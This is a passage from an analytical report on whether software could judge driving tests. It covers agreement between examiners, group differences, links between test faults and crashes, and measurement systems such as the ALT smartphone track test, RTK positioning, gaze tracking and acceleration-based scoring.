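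Agreement between examiners also depends on the scoring scheme. California's new test scored manoeuvres only at places chosen in advance, while the old test had examiners look for errors throughout the drive. The correlation between examiners' total points was 0.81 on the new test and 0.69 on the old. But pass-or-fail reliability on the new test still varied by office, from 0.66 (roughly 83% agreement) in San Jose to 0.95 (roughly 98%) in Westminster. In San Jose, one examiner failed 67% of applicants and the other failed 56% of the same people.

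Hagge also found a small sign of leniency at the pass mark. Applicants could lose up to 20 points and still pass. Among those who finished the test, 21 lost 19 points, 18 lost 20, and only five lost 21. Examiners may have been passing people who were one error over the limit. Software would not do this unless programmed to, and whether that would be an improvement depends on whether the examiners had a good reason for being lenient.

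Bjørnskau concludes that the examiner, not the candidate's driving, decided the result of more than one in four Norwegian driving tests. That is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreement may have come from what each examiner could see from their seat. But that much disagreement is still a poor result for a test that decides who may drive alone.

### How much a consistent machine would gain

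With both kinds of agreement in hand, it is possible to estimate how much more repeatable verdicts would become if a machine removed examiners' disagreements entirely. Suppose that those disagreements are random slips, as likely on a good drive as on a bad one. Let d be how often two examiners disagree about the same drive, and r the test-retest agreement that a judge without slips would reach. Then

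observed agreement = r × (1 − d) + (1 − r) × d

With the British 64% and the Swedish 7% disagreement, r is 66%. With the Norwegian 28% instead, it is 82%. These estimates are rough because they mix countries, but the British check tests suggest that Britain is closer to Sweden. If so, a machine that made no errors would raise test-retest agreement from 64% to about 66%, as long as the test itself stayed the same.

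The Swedish theory test also gives inconsistent verdicts, even though its 65 questions are multiple-choice and nobody has to judge a performance. *Licence to drive* estimated from about 12,000 tests that the test's pass/fail decisions have a consistency of about 0.80. Roughly one person in five would get a different result on an equivalent version, largely because the average score was very close to the pass mark.

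These agreement figures also provide a baseline for judging claims about a machine's accuracy. A system that agrees with an examiner 90% of the time does so slightly less often than a second examiner in Sweden and far more often than one in Norway. A high correlation between a machine's scores and an examiner's could also hide a consistent difference in strictness. *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Shumaker, 1994), which assessed California's old test, points out that two examiners can rank candidates in nearly the same order while one of them marks everybody lower.

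### Differences between groups, and whether examiners cause them

In Great Britain, men have passed the practical test more often than women in every year since 2007, by around five percentage points, although women pass the theory test more often. Smith, Christmas and colleagues (2025) set out to explain this in *Equality in the driving test*, a TRL report for DVSA. Men's higher practical pass rate raises doubt about how well the test predicts crashes, because men also have a higher risk of injury collisions once they start driving.

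The researchers analysed DVSA's records and interviewed learners, people who had recently passed, instructors and examiners. They suggested four possible explanations: men may be better prepared, more confident, less affected by stress, or less affected by the examiner. The records partly support the first three. For example, women who fail are more likely to blame nerves. But men fail more often for some faults that suggest overconfidence, such as not slowing down at a pedestrian crossing.

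Smith and colleagues suggest that women may pay more attention to an examiner's manner and start to worry about how they are doing. This would differ from biased marking, because the examiner would be affecting the drive itself and could still mark it correctly. DVSA's data were not designed to test this explanation. If it is true, an automated verdict would make no difference as long as the same person sat in the passenger seat and behaved the same way.

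Bjørnskau has more direct evidence on marking, because both members of each Norwegian pair judged the same drive. Male examiners passed 68% of the men and 56% of the women, while female examiners passed 52% and 63%. He suggests that male examiners, who were generally more experienced, may accept driving that is less correct but more normal.

The numbers are small enough that chance could easily explain this apparent favouritism towards one's own sex. The two gaps add up to about 23 percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 16 points. Women also don't seem to do worse on every driving test. In California, they passed the old road test slightly more often than men (69% against 66%), although Shumaker had no record of sex for a fifth of the sample.

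There is less evidence about ethnic background. In the Norwegian study, Bjørnskau classed eight candidates as foreign based on their names. They failed more often than other candidates, and their two examiners' scores differed by about five points more. The eight had also taken more driving school lessons and begun practising much later. When Bjørnskau adjusted for this, the extra gap between examiners shrank to two points. It was not statistically significant before or after the adjustment. The much larger Swedish study found only three links between examiners' disagreement and the background of candidates and examiners, and it describes all three as having logical explanations.

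There is little evidence that unfair marking by examiners causes the differences between groups, but there isn't enough data to rule it out. A system trained on past verdicts would learn those differences, whatever their cause.

### Faults on the test and crashes afterwards

Examiners can agree with each other and still have little idea who will crash, so researchers have also followed new drivers after the test.

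Baughan and Sexton report a follow-up of new drivers, who filled in a postal questionnaire about seven months after passing their test. It asked about accidents in their first six months and about how much, when and how they drove. The researchers could match 29,559 questionnaires to test records. Because all of these drivers had passed, they had between 0 and 15 driving faults and no serious ones.

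At first sight, the number of faults barely predicted accidents. The share of drivers who had been in an accident did not obviously rise from those with two faults or fewer to those with 14 or 15. Among women, it was possible to choose a cutoff above which drivers had significantly more accidents, but the relation was weak, and there was none among men.

The drivers with many faults turned out to differ in other ways. They were a little older, drove fewer miles, and more often drove rarely or never in the dark. All of that reduces the number of accidents a person can expect, however well they drive. The researchers therefore fitted a model that takes these things into account:

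accidents = miles^b1 × exp(b2/age + b3 × driving in the dark + b4 × driving faults)

The values b1 to b4 are estimated from the data. If b4 is above zero, each extra fault raises the expected number of accidents by the same factor, for people of the same age who drive the same distance and are equally likely to drive at night. The estimate of b4 was above zero and statistically significant.

A link between faults and accidents can be absent from the raw figures but appear after adjusting for mileage. Suppose that 1,000 drivers with few faults each drive 4,000 miles and have 160 accidents between them, while 1,000 drivers with many faults each drive 3,000 miles and have 150. The second group has slightly fewer accidents in total but more per million miles, at 50 compared with 40.

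It is debatable whether a licensing authority should judge drivers by their accidents per mile or by their total accidents. Baughan and Sexton see a case for failing people with many faults, because those drivers seem less safe mile for mile, more practice might help them, and nothing stops them from driving more next year. Letting them pass means relying on self-restraint that is not well understood. But Baughan and Sexton also point out that these drivers do not have more accidents in total. They warn that among beginners, miles driven reflects experience as well as exposure to danger, so it is uncertain what would happen if a particular driver began to drive more.

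Anyone running a trial of an automated verdict therefore has to choose the outcome measure before looking at the data. A system that predicts crashes per mile and one that predicts crashes per person could rank the same candidates quite differently. A system trained on raw crash counts might rate timid drivers as safer only because they drive less.

The test can also be useful even if its results are only weakly linked to crashes. Baughan and Sexton argue that its main purpose is to make learners practise, since most people who fail train more and try again. This is especially important in Britain, where the law doesn't require a minimum amount of training. A test could be very bad at distinguishing between the candidates who take it and still do a lot of good, provided that it reliably failed anyone who came much too early. Learners would presumably practise whatever a machine scored, so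 the choice of what to score would shape how people learn to drive.

Another kind of evidence for validity doesn't involve crashes. In California, 38 experienced drivers with clean records also took the new test, and 5% failed, compared with 48% of first-time applicants. Hagge reads this as support for the test, but acknowledges that the examiners could tell which group each driver belonged to. The result shows that the test can distinguish experienced drivers from beginners, which is much easier than telling which beginners are dangerous.

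### Whether examiners can spot a dangerous driver

Examiners may notice things that never appear on the fault sheet. In the Norwegian county of Rogaland, examiners and instructors doubted that the driving test was screening out risky drivers, and thought they could identify these drivers if allowed to use more of their own judgement. Brønnick, Boyesen and Bru (2005) tested this in *Farlig god sjåfør* ("Dangerously good driver").

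In one study, the examiner and the instructor each filled in a form about the candidate when they took the driving test. They rated the candidate's skills, estimated their risk of various kinds of accident, and gave an overall opinion on whether they should have a licence yet. The study included 1,141 candidates, all of whom passed. At least a year later, the researchers asked them about accidents and got 378 usable answers. About a third of these drivers (124) had been wholly or partly to blame for a mishap or accident without injuries.

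The instructors' ratings predicted accidents no better than chance. The same was true of the examiners' ratings for accidents without injuries. A statistical model based on everything the examiners had written down identified 4 of the 111 drivers who later had such an accident. It classified 66.8% of all drivers correctly, but predicting "no accident" for everyone would have been correct for 66.2%.

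Only three drivers had accidents with injuries, far too few for a model with eight predictors, which can fit almost any three cases by chance. The examiners' ratings did reach statistical significance for these accidents, and the model identified two of the three drivers. Brønnick and colleagues add that a single examiner may have rated all three, and they call the result tentative.

The Norwegian study could have missed a real ability to predict crashes. Most of the candidates did not answer the follow-up, men were especially likely to drop out, and, like other crash follow-ups, the study left out candidates who had failed. It is still a useful check on the confidence of the Dutch examiners in the interviews, who rarely learned how their candidates drove later. It found that examiners' impressions of the people they had passed were of almost no use for predicting crashes.

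The best predictors in the Norwegian study were the driver's sex and self-reported attitudes to safety, but even these were poor. The attitudes and self-ratings identified 11 of 120 drivers who had accidents.

### Simulators, video clips and recorded driving

A driving simulator can give every candidate exactly the same traffic, which removes a source of luck that no on-road test can avoid. It also records everything they do. Showing whether its scores reflect real driving requires separate evidence.

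Kappé, de Penning and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment in Driving Simulators*, reviewed the evidence at the start of a Dutch project to build a simulator test, with the CBR as a partner. One study they describe compared the simulator records of 804 learners with their later driving tests. Learners who made fewer steering errors in the simulator were more likely to pass first time, but the correlation was weak (0.18). If half of all learners passed first time, it would correspond to a pass rate of about 59% for the half with fewer steering errors and 41% for the other half. The reviewers suspect that the measures were too basic, because steering and lane keeping don't show how a driver deals with traffic.

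The review cites Allen and colleagues (2009), who found that people who took more risks during simulator training had higher accident rates on the road. This is the most relevant kind of evidence for a machine-scored test, because it links recorded behaviour to later accidents without relying on an examiner's judgement. But the review doesn't give the size of the effect, and a link across a group may be much too weak to decide whether one person should get a licence.

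An older Dutch system shows how a machine's accuracy can look better than it is. The ANWB driving schools used a short simulator drive to decide how many lessons a new student should buy. Researchers fitted a formula to the records of 160 students, then compared its advice with an instructor's for another 800. The correlation was 0.99, but the instructors could see the computer's advice before they gave their own. Agreement was also easier because the instructors and the computer used only three of the six possible lesson packages. Any comparison between a machine and an examiner will have the same flaw if the examiner sees the machine's result first.

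Britain already uses a video test of hazard perception in licensing. Candidates watch 14 clips of traffic and click when they notice a hazard starting to develop, scoring up to five points per hazard without any judgement by an examiner. Sagberg and Bjørnskau (2003), in *Inexperienced at the wheel*, gave a similar test to 130 new Norwegian drivers who had held a licence for one, five or nine months. Those with the least experience responded more slowly or less often. The test can therefore detect a few months' difference in experience, but this comparison doesn't show that slow responders have more crashes.

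The British figures on men and women are weak evidence for this. Women do better on the theory test, which includes the hazard clips, and they have fewer injury collisions as new drivers. Smith and colleagues note that theory test results match this difference in collisions, but practical test results do not. This doesn't show that the theory test is the better predictor for individuals, because women may prepare more carefully for it, and men and women differ in many other ways that affect how often they crash.

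Telematics, the recording of everyday driving by a phone or a device in the car, would avoid the shortage of events that makes a single test erratic. Months of driving contain far more hard braking than half an hour does, and under the Poisson model a total based on more events is steadier. But telematics would fully reintroduce the exposure problem. A new driver who commutes through a city at rush hour will brake hard more often than one who drives to the shops on Sunday mornings, and will probably have more collisions too. Hard braking could then predict crashes across thousands of drivers largely because it reflects where and when they drive. To be useful in a verdict, it would have to predict crashes among people who drive similar distances on similar roads.

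### Predicting for a group and judging one person

A measure can predict crashes well enough for an insurer and still be a bad reason to refuse someone a licence. Sex is the clearest example. In the study by Brønnick and colleagues, 67 of 164 men (41%) had caused a mishap or accident without injuries, compared with 57 of 214 women (27%). Failing all the men would have stopped the 67 who had caused one, but also the 97 who hadn't. Nobody proposes this, because a man who drives well has done nothing to deserve a fail and couldn't change the result by practising.

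Measures taken from the driving itself are fairer, because the candidate has at least some control over them. But they can still act as proxies for the candidate's background. If hesitant steering is more common among people who learned in a small town, a system may mark down a careful driver who learned there for resembling less careful ones. An examiner who records a missed mirror check can at least say when it happened.

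Crashes are also rare and partly random, which limits how well any score can predict them. Suppose a system could measure risk perfectly and found that one candidate would average 0.2 crashes in the first year and another 0.1. The first is twice as dangerous but still has an 82% chance of getting through the year without a crash, compared with 90% for the other, by the same formula that gives the chance of a drive with no serious errors. If the authority fails everyone like the first candidate, about four in five of them would not have crashed that year. It may decide that safer roads justify this, especially if a fail only means more practice and another attempt. But it could not honestly tell any one of them that they were going to crash, so it would need to be able to show them something they did wrong.

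## Experiments in measuring manoeuvres and gaze

An examiner can tell a candidate that they missed a mirror check or parked over a line. To do the same, a machine has to measure where the car went and where the driver looked, then apply rules about which measurements count as faults. This is easiest on a closed track.

In *ALT* (Automating License Testing), Nambi, Mehta and colleagues (2019) at Microsoft Research India asked whether a smartphone could run such a test. Their system, also called ALT, is the research basis of HAMS, which some Indian licensing offices use for official track tests. They objected that an examiner in the passenger seat can't easily watch the driver's eyes and that cameras on poles can't see them at all. They also complained that the cameras were expensive (a track with 15 of them cost about $100,000) and recorded only the car's path.

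ALT's phone sits on the windscreen just below the central mirror. The front camera films the driver and the rear camera films the road, both at 30 frames a second. The phone also records GPS and data from its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. After talking to trainers and testing staff in several cities, the researchers chose five exercises:

| Exercise | What counts against the candidate |
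|---|---|
| Reversing through an S-shaped track | Rolling forward more than twice |
| Reverse parking | Rolling forward more than twice, or finishing outside the box |
| Figure of eight | Stopping and reversing, poor speed control, or entering or leaving at the wrong point |
| Hill start | Rolling back more than 12 inches (30 cm), or stalling |
| Turns and lane changes | Not checking the mirrors first |

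To apply these rules, the researchers wanted the system to locate the car with an error of less than 15 to 20 cm and to detect a mirror check even if it was a single quick glance.

### Recovering the car's path

GPS on an ordinary phone can be wrong by several metres. Inertial sensors do better over a few seconds, but their small errors add up, and Nambi and colleagues cite an error of about 90 cm for paths calculated this way. ALT therefore relies mainly on the rear camera and a technique from robotics called visual SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map of the surroundings while working out where the camera is on that map:

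1. The software picks out distinctive points in a video frame, such as corners and edges.
2. It finds the same points in the next frame.
3. It calculates how the camera must have moved for the points to shift as they did.
4. It adds new points to the map and adjusts the map and the path until they fit together.

Visual SLAM has two weaknesses on a test track. In a sharp turn, the view changes so quickly that few points match from one frame to the next. A single camera also can't tell a small scene nearby from a large one far away, so the calculated path can have the right shape but the wrong size.

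The researchers fixed both problems with printed markers, which are square black-and-white patterns on sheets of A3 paper. Each marker is 26.7 cm wide, and a known width gives a distance. For a marker facing the camera,

distance = focal length × real width / width in the image

If the focal length is 1,500 pixels and the marker appears 80 pixels wide, it is 5 m away. The software uses that distance to set the scale for the rest of the map.

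Unlike earlier systems that relied on markers alone, ALT doesn't need a marker in view at all times, and nobody has to measure where each one stands. It needs only a few, in places where it would otherwise lose track of the camera's position. To find those places, the researchers treated the video frames as a network, with stronger links between frames that shared more points, and put markers where the links were weak. They placed six on the S-shaped track.

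With the markers, the error in the path fell to 20 cm across the manoeuvres. That is only just within the researchers' requirement, and it is large compared with some of the faults the system has to detect.

### Recovering the driver's gaze

Nambi and colleagues found that detecting mirror checks from head direction alone tended to fail in real driving, because drivers often glance around without turning their heads much. ALT uses both the head and the eyes. Its software finds 22 landmarks on the face, such as points on the nose, chin and eyes, and calculates from them how far the head is turned and tilted. It then crops the image around the eyes and passes it, with the two head angles, to a small neural network that estimates the direction of the driver's gaze.

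The angle from the driver's eyes to each mirror depends on the car, the seat and the phone's position, so ALT learns these angles at the start of each drive to identify mirror checks from gaze direction. Drivers look mostly at the road ahead, the left mirror and the right mirror, so their gaze directions form three clusters. The software removes the frames within one standard deviation of the average left-right angle, which are mostly looks at the road ahead. It then fits a bell curve to each of the two remaining groups and assigns later glances to the most probable cluster.

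This avoids a calibration exercise, but it assumes that the candidate checks the mirrors early in the drive. The test ought to catch a candidate who never does so, but the software would have no mirror clusters to find and might treat looks at the dashboard or the pavement as mirror checks.

Finally, a rule has to connect the glance to the manoeuvre. If the candidate checks the mirror six seconds before changing lane, the software needs a time limit to decide whether that check was recent enough.

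A detector with more inputs could be worse. *Dynamics of Driver's Gaze*, a 2018 study of gaze and manoeuvres, discusses an earlier system that learned to detect mirror checks partly from the car's own data and a road camera. The study questions whether such a system learns what the driver is doing or what the driver should be doing. Since most drivers check a mirror before changing lane, the system could infer a check from the lane change and credit a driver who never looked. ALT's gaze network avoids this because it receives only the eye image and the head angles.

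### What the trials measured

Nambi and colleagues tried ALT with several drivers at large driver training institutes, whose tracks and exercises resemble those of the official test. They also ran controlled outdoor trials where they could add instruments, including an eye tracker that the driver wore as a reference for gaze.

ALT detected mirror checks with an F1 score of 91%. F1 combines two kinds of error in a single figure:

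F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

An F1 score, like the single accuracy figure for a verdict, doesn't distinguish between errors with very different consequences. Suppose that drivers make 100 mirror checks. A detector that misses 16 and reports no false ones has an F1 score of 91%. So does a detector that finds all 100 but also reports 20 that never happened. The first would cause false fails among careful drivers, while the second would cause false passes among drivers who didn't look.

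A rule that fails drivers for one missing check would be unfair even with a fairly accurate detector. If software detects 91% of real checks and its misses are independent, a driver who makes all ten required checks has a 39% chance (0.91 to the power of ten) of getting credit for all of them. The rule would therefore fail about 61% of such drivers. The authority could allow a few missing checks, but then some candidates who really had missed them would pass. It could instead have somebody review the video, but that would bring human judgement back into the verdict.

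The eye tracker shows whether the phone measured gaze correctly. To check ALT's verdicts, researchers would have to compare them with a reference verdict, such as that of a panel of examiners. In 2019, *Smartphone-based driver license testing*, by Ghosh, Lingam and colleagues, announced a comparison between the phone's results and manual evaluation at an official Indian track, but its abstract gives no figure for agreement. Microsoft's project page, *HAMS*, gives an accuracy of 98% for the official tests but does not identify the reference used, so the figure is hard to interpret.

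### Satellites and light beams

The main alternative for measuring the path is real-time kinematic positioning (RTK), a more precise form of satellite positioning. An ordinary GPS receiver works out its distance from each satellite by timing a coded signal. RTK also uses the radio wave that carries the code, as ITS International's *ProPart AV trial crosses the line* explains. On the main GPS frequency, each wave is about 19 cm long, and a receiver can measure its position within a wave very precisely. What it doesn't know at first is how many whole waves lie between it and the satellite:

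distance = 19 cm × (whole waves + fraction of a wave)

A second receiver, the base station, stands at a known point nearby. The atmosphere distorts the signals to both receivers in nearly the same way, so comparing their measurements removes most of the error. Software can then solve for the number of whole waves. If it gets the number wrong by one, the distance to that satellite is off by 19 cm, about as much as ALT's total error. Trees, bridges and tall buildings can interrupt or reflect the signals, and the software must then solve for the number again.

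On open ground, RTK can be very accurate with cheap equipment. For a dissertation at the University of Southern Queensland, Castles built a system from low-cost receivers and ran it along a track whose course he knew. The sideways error was about 12 mm and the heading error was 0.45 degrees. The heading matters because an antenna gives the position of only one point on the car, and the heading is needed to calculate where the other points are. An error of 0.45 degrees shifts the calculated position of a corner 4 m from the antenna by about 3 cm.

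Car makers already rely on satellite positioning for similar work. In GPS World's *Testing autonomous vehicles inside and out*, an engineer at Racelogic, which makes vehicle-testing equipment, says driving robots use it to follow a path to within centimetres on tracks with a clear view of the sky. Satellite positioning doesn't record where the driver looks, so a test that includes mirror checks also needs a camera.

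John and Joseph (2013), in *ZigBee Based Wireless Data Acquisition Using LabVIEW for Implementing Smart Driving Skill*, lined an H-shaped track in India with infrared beams. A candidate who breaks any of the eight beams along the edges fails. Four more beams detect when the car enters or leaves a section, and the candidate also fails if a wheel sensor detects that the car has stood still there for more than one second.

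| Method | Equipment | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT | A phone in the car and a few printed markers | Path to about 20 cm, and gaze | Errors as large as some faults; poor light |
| RTK | Receiver and antennas on each car, a base station and a surveyed track | Path to a few centimetres | Needs a clear view of the sky; can't see the driver |
| Light beams | Twelve pairs of sensors on one track, and a wheel sensor | Whether the car crosses a line or stops | Can't tell a slight touch from a bad mistake |
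| Pole cameras | 15 cameras, at about $100,000 | Path only | Cost; can't see the driver |

A phone is the cheapest way to monitor both the car and the driver, but RTK is clearly better for judging whether a car is inside a box. An authority could use RTK to track the car's path and a phone to track the driver's gaze.

### Parallel parking, from path to verdict

Suppose a candidate has to park in a bay 6 m long and 2.2 m wide, with the kerb on one side and a painted line on the other. The car is 4 m long and 1.7 m wide. Under ALT's limit for reverse parking, the candidate may roll forward no more than twice.

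The raw path is a list of times, positions and headings. The software first turns each entry into the positions of the car's four corners. If the centre of the car is at (x, y) and the car points at angle θ to the kerb, a corner that is a metres ahead of the centre and b metres to its left is at

(x + a cos θ − b sin θ, y + a sin θ + b cos θ)

At the end of the manoeuvre, the centre of the car is 1.23 m from the kerb and the car points 2 degrees away from it. The corner nearest the painted line is therefore

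1.23 + 2 × sin 2° + 0.85 × cos 2° = 2.15 m

from the kerb. The line is at 2.20 m, so the car is inside the bay by 5 cm. Commercial software does much the same calculation: the manual for Racelogic's *Parking assist* describes a virtual three-sided bay and measures the distance from points on the vehicle to each side.

The system can only estimate the corner's position when it applies the rule. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 cm, roughly ALT's path error, it would place the corner over the line about 40% of the time and fail a candidate who had parked correctly. With a standard deviation of 3 cm, which RTK might achieve, this would happen about 5% of the time. The 40% figure could be too high for ALT, because a stationary car may be easier to locate than a moving one.

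A designer can reduce these false fails by allowing a margin. To bring the 40% down to 5%, the software would have to ignore any measured crossing of less than 28 cm. But a car that really was 28 cm over the line would then pass half the time. Better measurement would reduce both false fails and false passes.

Counting forward rolls also requires a minimum distance, because small errors in position can make a stationary car appear to move back and forth. This candidate rolled forward twice while reversing into the final position, and the car then rocked forward by 4 cm as they let go of the brake. They fail if the software counts that movement as a third roll, but pass if it ignores movements under 10 cm.

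Different people make these choices. Nambi and colleagues based ALT's exercises on India's motor vehicle rules and the advice of testing staff, but a rule that allows two rolls doesn't specify how far a car must move for it to count as a roll. An engineer can set such a threshold without meaning to set a driving standard. In the system built by John and Joseph, one second is both the longest permitted stop and the interval over which the circuit counts pulses from the wheel, so the limit may owe more to the electronics than to any opinion about good driving. According to the manual for Racelogic's *VBOX File Processor* (2014), the operator can also choose how many readings of the car's heading to average, with five as the default.

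A licensing authority should set all of these values itself, publish them and test how changing them affects the pass rate. It would also have to decide how much of an examiner's common sense to give up. A British examiner asks whether a driver could reasonably leave the car where it is, and might overlook a car that overlaps the painted line by 3 cm in an empty car park.

### Glasses, darkness and different faces

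Errors in gaze measurement are particularly unfair if they keep affecting the same people. A candidate who fails because of a random error will probably not encounter it again on a retest, but one whose glasses interfere with the camera will have the same problem at every attempt. Suppose that a system detects 95% of mirror checks by people without glasses and 85% by people with them. If every candidate made ten checks, the system would detect all ten for 60% of the first group and 20% of the second.

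Developers have long claimed to have dealt with some of these difficulties. Kar and Corcoran (2017), in *A Review and Analysis of Eye-Gaze Estimation Systems, Algorithms and Performance Evaluation*, describe a system that sorted drivers' gaze into 18 zones and reportedly worked by day and night and with glasses. Yet on its page about the research behind HAMS, Microsoft acknowledges that an ordinary phone camera has trouble even finding the driver's face at night, and its researchers were working on a version with a thermal camera. In daylight, dark sunglasses would cause a problem because they hide the eyes, leaving only head direction, which the ALT researchers had already found insufficient.

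Skin tone and eye shape could also affect how accurately a system measures gaze. Nambi and colleagues trained their gaze network on 60,000 computer-generated images of eyes because they knew of no large collection of real images labelled with gaze direction. They randomly varied the brightness and colour of the images to allow for differences in skin tone and lighting. That was sensible, but only tests on real people can show whether the network is equally accurate for everyone.

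*Evaluating Sensitivity Parameters in Smartphone-Based Gaze Estimation* (Gunawardena, Lui and colleagues, 2025) used a suitable design for such tests, although its participants were looking at phones, not driving. It compared a phone's estimates with those of a commercial infrared eye tracker and examined the effects of glasses or contact lenses, lighting, age, gender and head position. An authority that wanted to score mirror checks would need the same breakdown for drivers in moving cars, with misses and false alarms reported separately for each group.

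### Looking without seeing

Even a perfect gaze tracker would record only where the eyes point. As the Dutch examiners had noticed, some candidates look straight at a car and pull out anyway, perhaps because they are thinking about the next roundabout. *A Review of Driver Gaze Estimation and Application in Gaze Behavior Understanding* (2023) therefore claims too much when it treats gaze as showing a driver's awareness of the surrounding traffic and suggests that insurers could use it to assess risk.

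A driver can also see a hazard without looking directly at it. Someone who notices a car approaching from a side road at the edge of their vision may slow down without any eye movement that a camera could detect. Gaze direction can be ambiguous as well, since a driver looking at the left mirror and one looking at a shop behind it may have their eyes at nearly the same angle.

Gaze is much better evidence of whether a candidate followed a routine than of what they noticed. British examiners expect a candidate to look all round before reversing, even if nobody is there, and a camera could check this directly. But a learner who practised for such a test could look at each mirror at the expected times without taking anything in, and their gaze record would still look excellent.

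Adding more signals from the face doesn't solve this. Microsoft describes another system, AutoRate, which rates a driver's attentiveness from head position, gaze, eye closure, yawning and phone use. Its agreement with human annotators was 0.87. But the annotators judged how attentive the driver looked, and had no way of knowing what the driver had noticed.

The driver's next action is stronger evidence, and one of the Dutch examiners already relied on it. But a candidate may slow down for some other reason, and on a quiet drive there may be nothing to respond to. A system also needs data on what other road users were doing before it can use this evidence.

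## Experiments in judging behaviour in traffic

Software can compare a car's position with a painted line on a track, but traffic has few such fixed standards. Whether a candidate braked too hard, for example, depends on why they braked. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including Tom Driessen, who led the interviews with Dutch examiners, have since tried three ways of judging drivers on ordinary roads. They scored the car's movements, compared the driver with an automated driving system, and had a vision-language model rate what a camera recorded.

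### Scoring the car's movements

The cheapest approach uses only acceleration and GPS data. Driessen, Stefan and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Using mobile devices for driving test assessment* at the CBR's training centre, where experienced examiners play candidates so that trainees can practise. The actor gets a sheet describing the role and the intended result. The trainee in the passenger seat has to reach a verdict without seeing the sheet.

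In spring 2022, the researchers recorded 21 of these drives with a phone wedged into the back seat and a camera facing the road. They analysed nine, three in each of three cars with different drivers, and left out the others because of problems such as a phone that had moved between drives.

The software processed the recordings in four steps:

1. It averaged the acceleration over the whole drive. Speeding up, slowing down and turning roughly cancel out, which leaves gravity and shows how far the phone was tilted.
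2. It filtered out fast vibrations from the engine and the road surface.
3. It combined forward and sideways acceleration into one figure, a = √(forward² + sideways²).
4. It calculated jerk, which is how quickly that figure changes.

Jerk distinguishes abrupt driving from brisk driving. A driver who takes three seconds to reach a deceleration of 3 m/s² produces a jerk of 1 m/s³, while one who stamps on the brake and reaches it in half a second produces 6 m/s³.

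| Acted candidate | Car | Intended result | Mean acceleration (m/s²) | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Harsh accelerations per hour | Mean speed (km/h) | Time over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor road position | Peugeot | Fail | 0.86 | 0.35 | 35.4 | 36.1 | 8% |
| Poor vehicle control | Peugeot | Fail | 0.78 | 0.32 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 10% |
| Acts too early or too late | Peugeot | Fail | 0.77 | 0.33 | 30.1 | 36.1 | 13% |
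| Poor looking and position, stalls | Volkswagen | Fail | 0.82 | 0.38 | 43.2 | 37.3 | 12% |
| Aggressive | Volkswagen | Fail | 0.81 | 0.41 | 54.4 | 47.7 | 43% |
| Good, but merges once without looking | Volkswagen | Pass | 0.86 | 0.37 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 9% |
| Overcautious | Seat | Fail | 0.65 | 0.22 | 10.5 | 32.6 | 4% |
| Negligent looking | Seat | Fail | 0.77 | 0.27 | 33.3 | 37.0 | 11% |
| Good, with occasional poor looking | Seat | Pass | 0.82 | 0.30 | 41.0 | 38.4 | 8% |

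A harsh acceleration is a peak above 3 m/s² in any horizontal direction, so it includes hard braking and fast cornering. The acceleration figures come from the phone and the speeds from the camera's GPS.

The two extreme candidates are easy to spot. The overcautious one had about a third as many harsh accelerations as anyone else, and the aggressive one was over the speed limit for 43% of the drive, compared with at most 13% for anyone else.

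For the other seven drives, the measures predict the result poorly. The two drives that were supposed to pass rank second and fourth of the nine for harsh accelerations. Neither sensor records where the driver looks, and in the Seat, the candidate who failed for negligent looking drove more smoothly than the one who passed.

With only nine drives, a rule can also easily match the intended results by accident. For example, passing everyone who averaged between 38 and 40 km/h would reproduce all nine, but no licensing authority would want that rule.

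The master's thesis *Assessing driving behaviour using acceleration thresholds* (Stefan, 2022) analysed what appear to be the same 21 drives. Earlier researchers had set the limit for aggressive manoeuvres at values from 0.1 g to 0.5 g (about 1 to 5 m/s²), so Stefan derived limits from the drives the examiners acted out. These limits separated desired from undesired driving with 50% to 83% accuracy, averaging 69%. Accuracy would probably be lower with real candidates, because the analysis left out negligent drivers, whose faults have no direct link with acceleration, and Stefan tested the limits on the same small dataset used to derive them.

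The advantage of acting is that researchers know the intended result before the drive starts, but that result still depends on the local rules. One of the two passing candidates merged without looking, which a British examiner could well mark as a serious fault, an automatic fail.

### Differences between cars and devices

All three drives in the Volkswagen had higher jerk than any drive in the other two cars. The good candidate in the Volkswagen had a mean jerk of 0.37, compared with 0.30 for the good candidate in the Seat and 0.22 for the overcautious one. Driessen and colleagues suggest that the type of car affects the readings through its suspension and engine power.

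That is plausible, but the study can't separate the effects of the car, the driver and the weather. It rained for all three Peugeot drives, while the Volkswagen drives were sunny and the Seat drives cloudy. A licensing authority that lets candidates bring their own cars would need to know how much each factor matters before applying a single limit to everyone.

Even two devices in the same car gave different counts of harsh accelerations. In the good drive in the Seat, the phone recorded 41.0 per hour and the camera 28.9. If the authority had set a limit of 35 per hour, the candidate would have failed by the phone's count but passed by the camera's. Jerk measurements were much more consistent between the devices, with a correlation of 0.996 across the nine drives.

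### An aggressive drive on quiet roads

The aggressive candidate drove more gently than the good candidate in the same Volkswagen as measured by mean acceleration (0.81 m/s² against 0.86), although the same person played both parts.

The route explains most of this. The aggressive drive was through the countryside, and 69% of the driving time was on roads with a 60 km/h limit, according to the study's table of routes (the study's text gives 77%). There were only 17 sharp curves per hour, including turns at intersections, compared with 62 in the good drive. The driver had few opportunities to drive aggressively except by speeding, and spent several minutes behind another vehicle. When the car entered a small village, the jerk rose sharply.

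A simplified calculation shows how a route can reverse the ranking. Suppose that both drivers average 0.7 m/s² on straight roads. In sharp curves, the aggressive driver averages 2.7 and the good one 2.3. If the aggressive driver spends 5% of the time in curves and the good one 15%, their overall averages are

aggressive: 0.05 × 2.7 + 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.80

good: 0.15 × 2.3 + 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.94

The aggressive driver is rougher in every curve but still gets the lower average, so Driessen and colleagues also compared acceleration within curves. In mild curves, the aggressive candidate averaged 1.65 m/s², the highest of the nine, while the good candidate in the same car averaged 1.30. This correction helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because in sharp curves the candidate who stalled and did not look properly had the highest figure, 2.87 m/s² against 2.68 for the aggressive one.

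The shape of the road also gives no information about who else was on it. As an illustration, the researchers ran an object detector on the video of the aggressive drive. It counted the people ahead and estimated the distance to the next car from how wide that car appeared. It covered only objects straight ahead, so it would have missed a cyclist alongside, and a count of pedestrians doesn't show whether one was about to cross.

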